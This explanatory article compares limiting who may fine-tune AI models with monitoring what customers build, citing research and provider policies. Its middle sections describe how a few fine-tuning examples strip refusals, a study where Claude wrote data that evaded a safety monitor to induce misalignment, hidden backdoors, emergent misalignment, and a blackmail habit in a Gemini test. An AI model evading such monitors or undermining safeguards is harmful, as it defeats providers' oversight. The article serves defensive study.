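# Restricting model customization versus policing what users build

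## What is a provider choosing between when others customize its model?

Model customization is the adaptation of an existing AI model to a particular purpose, usually by someone other than the company that built it. A bank may want a chatbot that can answer questions about its products, and a hospital may want one that drafts notes in its house style. Neither can afford to build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Both therefore start from a model that a provider such as OpenAI or Meta has already trained.

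The provider has usually also trained that model to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or help with a crime. Customers can weaken these refusals, on purpose or by accident, or build something harmful without triggering them. A provider can limit in advance which features customers get, what data they may train on, and which tasks they may train for. Or it can let them build, watch what happens, and act against those who break its rules. Many providers do some of both. How well any mixture works depends heavily on the form of customization, because that determines who holds the model and who can see it in use.

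### Three ways to customize a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Building a custom assistant does not change them. In OpenAI's version, according to its help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*, builders can add written instructions, reference files, tools such as web search, and connections to outside services, while the weights stay with OpenAI. Builders cannot read other people's conversations with their assistants, but OpenAI may keep a copy of even a temporary chat, which does not appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI does not audit what outside services do with the data an assistant sends them, so it loses sight of the data at that point. OpenAI plans to retire these assistants, on a standard date of December 11, 2026, in favor of plugins, which can also combine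 instructions with connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*.

Fine-tuning goes further, because it changes the model's weights through additional training on a smaller dataset. Through a fine-tuning API, a hosted service, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains a custom version of the model, and the customer receives an address to send requests to. The weights normally stay on the provider's servers. On one of Microsoft's hosted services, for example, the customer has exclusive use of the fine-tuned model and can delete it at any time, but cannot download it. The company that runs the servers can therefore see how the model is used, but it is not always the company that made the model. Microsoft hosts other developers' models and says that it does not share customers' logs or content with them. A developer may therefore create a model's safeguards but be unable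 to see how customers use the model, which leaves the policing to the host.

With open weights, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can download, change and run them. The developer does not see users' prompts and cannot recall the copies. In their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that people commonly share their modifications openly, either as complete altered models or as adapters, which are small files of weight changes that attach to a base model. Most of this may be harmless. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes fine-tuning open-weight models as the main way for practitioners with little expertise, computing power or data to use AI.

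### One fine-tuning job, from sign-up to daily use

A hypothetical company sells study software to high schools and wants a tutor that explains things the way its textbooks do. It chooses a fine-tuning API.

At sign-up, the provider decides whether this company gets the feature and for which models. It can ask who the customer is and what the tutor is for, and require the company to accept a usage policy, the provider's written rules on what its models may do. It can also close the feature to new customers, as OpenAI did for fine-tuning on its self-serve platform on May 7, 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists January 6, 2027 as the date when existing customers lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs.

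Next the company writes sample questions with ideal answers and uploads them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of only ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The provider can inspect the data at this stage. Microsoft, for example, scans it automatically. If the scan finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm.

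The company then picks a base model and a training method. Because training runs on the provider's machines, the provider can restrict the settings, add its own safety examples, or limit how much the weights change.

After training, the provider can test the model before releasing it to the customer. OpenAI assesses the model in 13 categories, including hate, sexual content involving minors, and advice on illegal acts. If the model misses the pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft also tests models between training and deployment.

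Once the company connects the tutor to its app and students begin to use it, every question and reply passes through the provider's servers. The provider can filter individual replies or look for suspicious patterns across an account. If it finds a violation, it can warn the company, withdraw the model or close the account.

An **upstream restriction** is any limit that applies before the customized model is in use. On this timeline, that covers the decisions at sign-up, the scan of the uploaded data and the controls on training. **Downstream enforcement** means monitoring a customized model in use and acting against violations of the rules. The test of the finished model has features of both. It resembles a restriction because it happens before any student uses the model and can stop the product from launching. But the provider is judging what the customer has built, as it would in enforcement,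 and can repeat the test months later when the model is live.

This timeline is shorter for the other two kinds of customization. A custom assistant involves no training, so the provider has no training run to control and no new weights to test. With open weights, the developer's part ends at publication, before most of the customizing begins.

Li and colleagues divide the process differently, into the periods before, during and after tuning, and they tested attacks and defenses from each. Defenses designed for one period rarely held against attacks from another, so the results count against looking for a single best stage at which to apply checks.

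### Why fine-tuning can undo safety training

Late in a model's development, its makers train it to refuse some requests, using sample refusals and human judgments of its answers. The resulting behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to make the customer's sample answers more probable. The standard method minimizes the sum, over all examples, of −log *p*(answer | prompt), where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the desired answer. That sum does not reward the model for continuing to refuse requests that are absent from the customer's examples.

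*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made providers' exposure plain, though the models it tested are now mostly of historical interest. They were GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions based on the uses prohibited by the two companies' policies, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20 through OpenAI's public service, raised its harmfulness rate, the share of answers that scored 5, from 1.8% to 88.8%. The researchers also trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers that were not designed to do damage.

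| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argued that a little data can undo safety training because that training mostly changes how a reply begins. A version of Llama 2 without any safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than an opening phrase, and a few training steps can undo that learning. In a safety-trained Llama 2, six update steps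 on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Newer work locates the weak point inside the model. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, retrained all the weights of two newer open models on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The models still had an internal signal for refusing, but the signal for complying had become stronger in the last layers. When the researchers copied the final layer's internal state from an intact model into its weakened version, they recovered 96.9% of the lost margin in favor of refusing. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers to zero, so this kind of damage takes little data to repair, provided that someone notices it.

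Those figures come from fairly rough training. In the same run, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which an attentive customer would probably have noticed. A customer would have been less likely to notice the damage to Qwen, which lost under five points on MMLU even though its refusals collapsed nearly as badly. Gentler methods delay the loss of refusals. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed, Llama answered only 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, so it is unknown how far these results apply to them.

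A provider cannot guarantee a safe model by filtering out the few harmless-looking training examples that do the damage. Guo and colleagues tried something close to this on a version of Llama with some extra safety training. Training it on 100 random Alpaca examples produced a harmful-answer rate of 83.0%, and the rate was still 54.2% when they chose the 100 examples that conflicted least with the safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives a theoretical reason: even if the first updates leave the safety-relevant directions in the weights untouched, further training bends toward them, and under the paper's assumptions the loss of safety grows early on with the fourth power of training time. Better safety training before customization might provide that guarantee, but *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes deep alignment as an open challenge.

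### Four problems that call for different controls

The experiments above mix two situations that a provider has to treat differently. The first is the **deliberate removal of safeguards** by a customer who wants a model that no longer refuses. The second is their **accidental loss**. The imaginary study company could cause this by training only on good textbook answers, and might then offer the tutor to teenagers, believing it still refuses harmful requests. Scanning the training data has some chance of catching deliberate removal but almost none of catching accidental loss, because in that case the data contains nothing harmful. Testing the finished model can catch both, and an honest customer will want to know the result.

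**Added dangerous ability** is a separate matter, in which the customer teaches the model something harmful that it could not do before. The 2023 experiments provide little evidence about this. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), Stanford HAI's policy brief on the results, notes that the researchers never trained the models on the specific harmful tasks they later performed. The researchers inferred that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and exposed behavior the models already had. The harm a model can do without guardrails thus depends on what the base model knew, while added ability depends on what the customer's data contains. A test that only counts refusals may miss added ability.

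The last case is a **harmful product built on an intact model**. Suppose someone sets up a custom assistant that poses as a bank's help desk and asks people for their account details. Each message reads like ordinary customer service, and because the weights are unchanged, there is no training file to scan. The assistant's instructions might reveal the scheme. If they don't, only the pattern of use will.

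The Stanford brief advised policymakers to focus on downstream use, information sharing and risk reduction more than on whether a model is open or closed, because fine-tuning APIs make the two more alike. It had good evidence that safeguards can be removed from both kinds of model, since fine-tuning on ten examples was enough in each case. The two differ more after the safeguards are gone, because a host can switch off a fine-tuned model on its own servers, but nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer.

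### How to count what a check catches

Comparing controls requires three rates. The **detection rate** is the share of harmful cases that a check catches. The **evasion rate** is the share of harmful cases that it misses, whether or not anyone tried to avoid detection. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 20 are harmful. Its check flags 15 of the 20, so the detection rate is 75% and the evasion rate is 25%. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless jobs, a false positive rate of 5%. Because harmful jobs are rare, even this low rate means that 49 of the 64 flagged customers, about three in four, have done nothing wrong.

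The harmfulness rate in the table above is a separate measure, because it describes a model rather than a check. The 2023 study also tested some checks on 100 harmful instructions. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17%, and two other widely available tools, Detoxify and Perspective API, flagged 6% and 4%, so the three tools' evasion rates ranged from 83% to 96%. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100 examples, but it flagged none of a different set of ten that also removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Because all 100 examples were harmful, the test gives no false positive rate for GPT-4, and a tool that flagged everything would have scored just as well.

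## What happens when a provider limits who can customize a model, how, and for what?

A provider that doesn't offer fine-tuning prevents all harmful fine-tuning on its own platform, but it also turns away every harmless customer. Most providers instead limit fine-tuning to certain models, training methods, and customers, and require approval for a few sensitive kinds of work.

### Which models customers can train

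In August 2026, OpenAI still let existing customers fine-tune five models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, two smaller versions of it, GPT-4o for tasks with images, and o4-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. For new work without fine-tuning, its developer guide *Model optimization* recommended the much newer GPT-5.6.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has offered less. It does not provide fine-tuning through its own API and tells interested customers to ask their contact at the company. Its public offer, announced in Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, covered one small model from March 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, and ran through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. In mid-2026 this was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and it was listed for only one region. By then, customers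 could no longer start new fine-tuning jobs on it. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Amazon had moved the model to "Legacy" status in that region on March 10, which rules out such jobs, and it retired the model there on September 10.

Google has been less restrictive. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its leading model, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not allow fine-tuning of theirs. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026, two days after it released the newer Gemini 4 Neon. Google also hosts training for its open-weight Gemma 4 models, which it lists in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.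 Microsoft has likewise added training for open models from other developers, including Ministral-3B and Qwen3 32B.

Confining customers to older models could reduce harm, because a model that has lost its refusals is still limited by its abilities. But if someone can download a more capable model and train it at home, the restriction does little more than keep them from using the provider's servers. OpenAI's guide does not explain why only certain models can be customized, and the reason could be cost or caution.

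### Which methods and settings they get

OpenAI's platform had four training methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning, the method in the tutor example, and the second was a version of it for images. The third, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and suits tone and style. In the fourth, reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that scores the model's output, so no ideal answers are needed.

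Unlike the others, this last method can only build on answers the model already produces. It raises the expected score, which for each prompt is the sum over possible answers of *p*(answer | prompt) × score(answer), rather than making the customer's own answers more probable. The platform estimates that sum by sampling several answers and grading them, then adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring answers more probable. If the model never produces a good answer, the platform has none to reinforce, so OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns customers that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve at it this way.

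For a provider worried about adding dangerous abilities, reinforcement fine-tuning is only partly a safer method to offer, because it can still strengthen an ability that the model has in a weak form. OpenAI presents the warning as advice on choosing a method, not as a safeguard.

The limits on settings look even less like safety measures. OpenAI capped reinforcement training files at 50,000 examples, but ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. OpenAI also screened the files automatically, which is a different kind of control. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement job when it has cost $5,000, according to the company's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The customer can then resume it with no further limit, so the pause mainly protects the customer's budget.

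Microsoft also restricts the form a grader can take. A grader can compare the model's text with a reference answer, get a score from another model, run the customer's own Python code, or combine several of these methods. The code has no network access and can run for at most two minutes. These rules protect Microsoft's machines, but the customer still decides what earns a high score.

Google offers a second method for Gemini as well, which it describes in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning*.

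### Which customers and which tasks

When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o in August 2024, it opened access to every developer on a paid plan. According to the launch post, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), the company relied on later controls, running automated safety tests on the fine-tuned models and monitoring whether applications followed its usage policies.

OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020 as a private beta, and every application had to pass a review before going live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the product was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list, crediting progress on safety. On November 9, 2022, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations.

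Scale is a likely reason for the change. A reviewer can ask a hundred companies sensible questions about their plans, but after OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, thousands of organizations trained hundreds of thousands of models. Reviewers also judge a product before launch by what its developer says it will do, and more staff would not fix that weakness, since whoever built the fake bank help desk would presumably have described it as a customer service tool.

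Providers still approve individual tasks where the work is unusually sensitive. Google offers versions of its Gemini 4 models for cybersecurity, with "permissive" in their technical names, and restricts them to defensive work it has approved through its Fairwind Program. Google alters the models itself and chooses who gets them, so security teams get a model suited to their work without being able to change its weights. OpenAI appears to grade access in a similar way. It tells users of a cybersecurity preview that will close in February 2027 to move to the most capable cybersecurity model "available to you".

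Providers can relax these limits too. Until November 17, 2026, Google required approval for each project that used AlphaGenome, its model for analyzing DNA. Any Google Cloud project can now deploy the model without a request.

Other admission rules have little to do with what a customer intends to build. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only and directs interested customers to their account team. It closed training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to newcomers after March 31, 2026, according to the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). That cutoff applied regardless of a customer's safety record.

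| Company | Models open to fine-tuning | Methods | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o | Supervised, image, preference | Existing customers who have recently used a fine-tuned model, until January 6, 2027 |
| Anthropic (2026) | None on its own API | None listed | Customers must ask their Anthropic contact |
| Google (November 2026) | Gemini 3.8 Flash and open Gemma 4 models, among others | Supervised and preference for Gemini; supervised and distillation for open models | Google Cloud customers generally |
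| Microsoft (mid-2026) | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o, o4-mini, GPT-5, and open models such as Qwen3 32B | Supervised and reinforcement, depending on the model | Invited customers for GPT-5, existing customers for GPT-4o, customers generally for most others |

### OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform in three steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On July 2, it stopped accepting new jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting them from the remaining customers.

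Models that customers have already trained will keep running only briefly after that date. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model together with its base model. It has scheduled GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for shutdown on January 14, eight days after the last training jobs. Customers lost reinforcement fine-tuning earlier, because it worked only with o4-mini, which OpenAI had scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026, along with GPT-4.1 nano.

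As a result, the hypothetical study company could no longer sign up. If it had built its tutor on GPT-4.1 in 2025, the tutor would stop working in the middle of a school year unless the company could arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team, which is sometimes possible. The company would have had three months to prepare, because OpenAI announced the January 14 date on October 14. OpenAI's general policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster timeline, and it cites no such concern for these four.

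OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, though not in its public schedule. Sawers (2026) quotes the email in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, an article for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", it continued, so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The quoted passages do not mention safety or misuse.

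The closure's design fits that commercial explanation. The July rule sorted customers by whether they had recently used a fine-tuned model, so it would not have excluded a customer who was misusing one every day. Amazon applies a similar rule when it retires models on Bedrock for ordinary reasons. New customers cannot use a Legacy model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity. In May 2026, the same month OpenAI began turning newcomers away, Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-5 generally available to invited customers.

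Some developers suspected other motives. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one guessed that the company was short of computing power. This is speculation, but it is compatible with the stated reason, because a little-used service can still tie up expensive machines.

Whatever the motive, the closure also restricts misuse. New customers can't use OpenAI's platform to remove a model's refusals, and from January existing customers won't be able to either. Whether this leads to fewer harmful models overall depends on what the excluded customers do next.

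### Where excluded customers can go

Many of them may not leave. If OpenAI is right about its newer models, a company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to produce tidy reports can now get them with better instructions. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI. Voss sees a split between a small elite that trains models more than ever and a majority that has moved its effort into prompts, tools and tests. But in another forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters reported that instructions and reference documents were not enough to keep a personality consistent.

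Customers who want to stay with OpenAI's models can try Microsoft. In February 2026, before the closure began, Microsoft invited developers to bring over their training data and reuse their existing OpenAI code. It planned to let customers train GPT-4.1 until it retired the base model, and to keep their fine-tuned versions running for another year, whereas OpenAI switches off the fine-tuned version with the base model. Customers who switch are moving from one supervised platform to another, where the host still scans the data and tests the result.

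Moving to open weights changes more. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a training service called Tinker. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, customers choose among open-weight models, up to a version of Qwen with 235 billion parameters. They write their own training procedure from basic operations, such as one that computes an update and one that samples answers. The company runs the machines, and the training produces LoRA adapters. Tinker's customers can build their own methods, including reinforcement learning with any reward they can program, whereas OpenAI's customers chose from four methods.

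Thinking Machines launched Tinker as a private beta, and developers had to request access. The early users came from Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their projects included proving theorems and reasoning about chemistry.

Under its January 2026 *Service Terms of Use*, Thinking Machines Lab may also let Tinker customers download the weights of certain open models, along with any modifications they have made, and run them in their own environment. The company's own models are excluded unless it agrees otherwise in writing. Customers must follow an acceptable use policy and any terms set by the original developer, and they are responsible for their training data.

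The company reserves the right to monitor use of the service, automatically or manually, but has no obligation to. It can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer has broken the policy or poses a security risk. Departing customers normally get 30 days to export their data and weights, but not if the company ended the agreement because of a breach. That exception may leave a violator without the model, but only if they haven't already downloaded the weights.

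Together AI offers a similar service to Tinker. In *Together Post-Training*, it advertises training for open models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and describes the results as custom models that the customer owns. Someone with suitable hardware can train an open model without a hosting company.

Excluded customers could move to these services, but that isn't evidence that they did. One developer in the forum thread about character creation asked whether others had explored an alternative, but a few such remarks don't establish how many customers moved. OpenAI's notices also give no figures for misuse on its platform before the closure or for any fall since. Even a fall to zero would overstate the benefit if some of those users moved elsewhere. For example, if 20 people had been using the service to build harmful models and 12 of them moved to open weights, the closure would have prevented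 at most eight harmful models, and the other 12 would now be running out of OpenAI's sight.

The 12 might also be unrepresentative. A better model that follows instructions well is a good substitute for fine-tuning if the aim is a consistent report format, but a poor one if the aim is a model that no longer refuses, because the newer model still has its safety training. People with harmful aims may therefore have more reason to move than ordinary customers do, although those who were only experimenting may be less willing to learn a new system.

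Researchers could use the staggered dates to study this by comparing the organizations that OpenAI cut off in May and July with those that kept access, and looking for a matching rise in harmful jobs at other hosts. OpenAI has the records of which organizations lost access, while its competitors have the records of jobs run on their services. No host has records of models that people trained on their own machines.

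## Can harmful customization be stopped during training?

A provider that keeps its fine-tuning service open can still try to prevent harmful customization after a customer uploads data. It can screen the data and refuse to train on it if it looks harmful, or it can train in a way that preserves the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Screening is cheap, and Microsoft already does it, but it works best on data that a reader would recognize as harmful. Changing the training method can preserve refusals even when harmful examples get past the screen, although researchers have shown this mostly on small open models.

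### How Microsoft screens a training file

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide written for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes a check that runs while the service imports the customer's file, before training starts. The check covers violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If anything in the file exceeds a severity level that Microsoft sets in advance, the job fails, and Microsoft does not charge for it.

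Customers cannot adjust the threshold, even if Microsoft has let them loosen the filters on a finished model. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described a customer with that permission whose training job failed because of violent examples that the customer's classifier needed to learn from. The error message gave a count of 70 for violence and referred to line numbers, which suggests that the software scores a file line by line.

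The severity level is hard to set. The study company's history questions might include an account of a massacre, which is violent but belongs in a history course. Small error rates also add up over a long file. Suppose a check wrongly flags one harmless line in 1,000, and a single flag fails the job. A harmless file of 50 lines then has a 5% chance of being rejected, while one of 1,000 lines has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). A provider that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to set a lenient level, which lets through more of the mildly harmful material.

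Microsoft's privacy rules also limit what the check can retain. The evaluation runs in a private workspace in the same region as the customer's other resources, and Microsoft does not store the training data for it. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. This is reassuring for a hospital with confidential notes, but it leaves Microsoft with no archive from the evaluation to search later for patterns across several files.

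### Dangers outside the four categories

Microsoft based the check on its ordinary content filters, which are designed to catch text that is unpleasant or dangerous to read. The filters cover four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. None of these covers cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or fraud. The check is therefore poorly suited to catching customization that gives a model dangerous abilities, because a technical document can be dangerous without containing anything in the four categories.

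Microsoft does test base models for some dangerous knowledge. The leaderboards that help customers choose a model include scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which tests knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber threats. A higher score means more dangerous knowledge. But those scores describe a model before customization, and the guide to the training check mentions nothing comparable for the customer's data.

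Some data outside the categories can also do damage that has little to do with its subject. Researchers found that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure computer code, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In this effect, known as emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes the model misbehave much more broadly. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models trained to reason. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists further causes from the literature, including incorrect advice and even harmless or unrelated data.

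Adding "insecure code" to the list of categories would help with one of these causes, but it would also flag some honest customers, since many have buggy code in their files. It would not help with harmless data, because the screen would find no harmful content there.

### Why judging examples one at a time has a limit

A line-by-line check gives each example a severity score and rejects the file if any score is above the threshold. But during training, each example slightly adjusts the same weights, so the finished model reflects the combined effect of all the examples.

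If 1,000 training examples each move the weights by 0.01 units in unrelated directions, the movements largely cancel and the total is about 0.3 units. If they all move the weights in the same direction, the total is 10 units. A check that measures how far each example moves the weights separately gives identical results for both sets of examples.

Ordinary records can also teach a model a harmful pattern that no single record shows. A bank might train an assistant on 5,000 letters rejecting loan applications, each with a plausible reason. Only someone who compared the letters would notice that the bank had refused nearly everyone from one neighborhood, but the assistant could learn that pattern.

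The UK AI Security Institute paper *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, concluded that defenses that look for individual harmful samples are fundamentally limited in how well they can prevent the misuse of fine-tuning. Two studies from autumn 2026 support that conclusion in different ways.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that a Claude model, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still made a small research model misaligned. They deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practice against the monitor. The monitor is also only one of several defenses Anthropic relies on, so the result does not show how likely someone is to get past all of them. A hosted service can deny its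 customers much of Claude's advantage by keeping its monitor private, limiting how often they can resubmit a file, and reviewing accounts after repeated rejections.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue, when the training set also contains clean, contrasting data. They tested misalignment on a model with 8 billion parameters. When the cue was present, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time after training on the suspect examples alone and 15.7% of the time after training on the mixture. The rise is modest and the model is small, but a provider that trained a trial model on only the suspicious examples and found nothing wrong could not conclude that the whole file was safe.

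Filtering training data can fail to remove unwanted habits from a model even when nobody is trying to defeat the filter. Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind. They studied three habits of a version of Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the "teacher", the model that had written the sample answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both habits, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda do not yet know which features of the remaining data carry the habits over.

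Although a developer can change the teacher model that generates answers for its own training data, a fine-tuning host can hardly rewrite a customer's answers, because the customer is paying to have the model learn them.

A competent screen should still stop many files as crude as the ten openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also warns honest customers before training begins. But a file that passes may produce a harmful model, which is a reason to protect the model during training as well.

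### Adding a safety term to the training objective

To protect a model's refusals during fine-tuning, a provider can add safety examples of its own, typically harmful requests paired with refusals, and minimize

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

The task loss is the standard fine-tuning loss on the customer's examples, and the safety loss is the same loss on the provider's safety examples. The provider chooses λ, which is zero or larger and sets how much the safety examples count. If λ is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. The easiest way to build this is to mix safety examples into the customer's file. Adding more of them has much the same effect as raising λ.

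In a toy model with a single weight, *w*, a larger λ raises the task loss. Suppose the task loss is (*w* − 1)², which is lowest at *w* = 1, and the safety loss is *w*², which is lowest at *w* = 0. The total loss, (*w* − 1)² + λ*w*², is lowest at *w* = 1/(1 + λ), which moves further from 1 as λ grows.

| λ | Best *w* | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
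| 9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Increasing λ from 1 to 9 reduces the safety loss by 0.24 but raises the task loss by 0.56. In general, reducing the safety loss by a further small amount at the solution raises the task loss by about λ times that amount. If λ is too large, the study company's tutor might never fully learn the textbook's way of explaining things, or it might start refusing reasonable questions about wars and drugs.

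A real model has billions of weights, and questions about fractions have little in common with requests for malware, so the two goals need not conflict this sharply. Tests of Lisa, a defense from 2024, give an idea of how much task performance is lost in practice. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, and penalizes the model for drifting far from its earlier weights. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama-2-7B with four tasks. They measured a harmful score, the share of answers to malicious prompts that an automated moderator flags. On average, Lisa cut this score from 33.6% to 15.3% and reduced task performance from 62.6% to 61.0%. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got worse results on Gemma2-9B, where the harmful score rose from 27.3% to 32.2% and accuracy fell by two points.

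These methods only work if the provider controls the training objective. Microsoft and OpenAI could use them on their supervised services without changing what the customer uploads, although Microsoft's guide describes checks only on the data and the finished model. This would be harder on Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's service, because customers write their own training procedures. Nobody can impose the extra term on a downloaded model, so developers of open weights look for safeguards that resist tampering.

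### Antibody: making harmful examples count for less

Antibody, the defense that Nguyen and colleagues propose, starts before any customer arrives. During the provider's own safety training, they add a term for how easily the model could learn to give harmful answers:

sharpness = harmful loss now − lowest harmful loss within a short distance of the current weights

The harmful loss is the usual training loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, so it is high when the model is unlikely to comply. If the sharpness is large, a small change in the weights would make compliance much more likely. Reducing the sharpness moves the model to a flat region, where harmful examples produce only small updates. This stage also has a λ, but the method recalculates it at every step, and it falls to zero whenever the ordinary safety update already reduces the sharpness enough.

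When the customer's data arrives, the basic objective would add safety examples to it. Antibody instead changes how much each of the customer's own examples counts. For every example it computes

score = log [ *p*(customer's answer | prompt) / *p*(refusal | prompt) ]

where the refusal is a stock sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request." It then turns the scores within each small batch into weights that add up to one. In the setting that Nguyen and colleagues used, an example's weight is proportional to the ratio inside the brackets. Take a batch of two. For a math problem, the customer's answer is ten times as likely as a refusal, and for a harmful request it is a tenth as likely. The ratios are 10 and 0.1, so the math problem gets a weight of about 0.99 and the harmful request about 0.01.

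These weights would become unreliable if the model started refusing less consistently during training. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add one more term to the earlier safety training to teach the model to keep refusing after a simulated step in a harmful direction.

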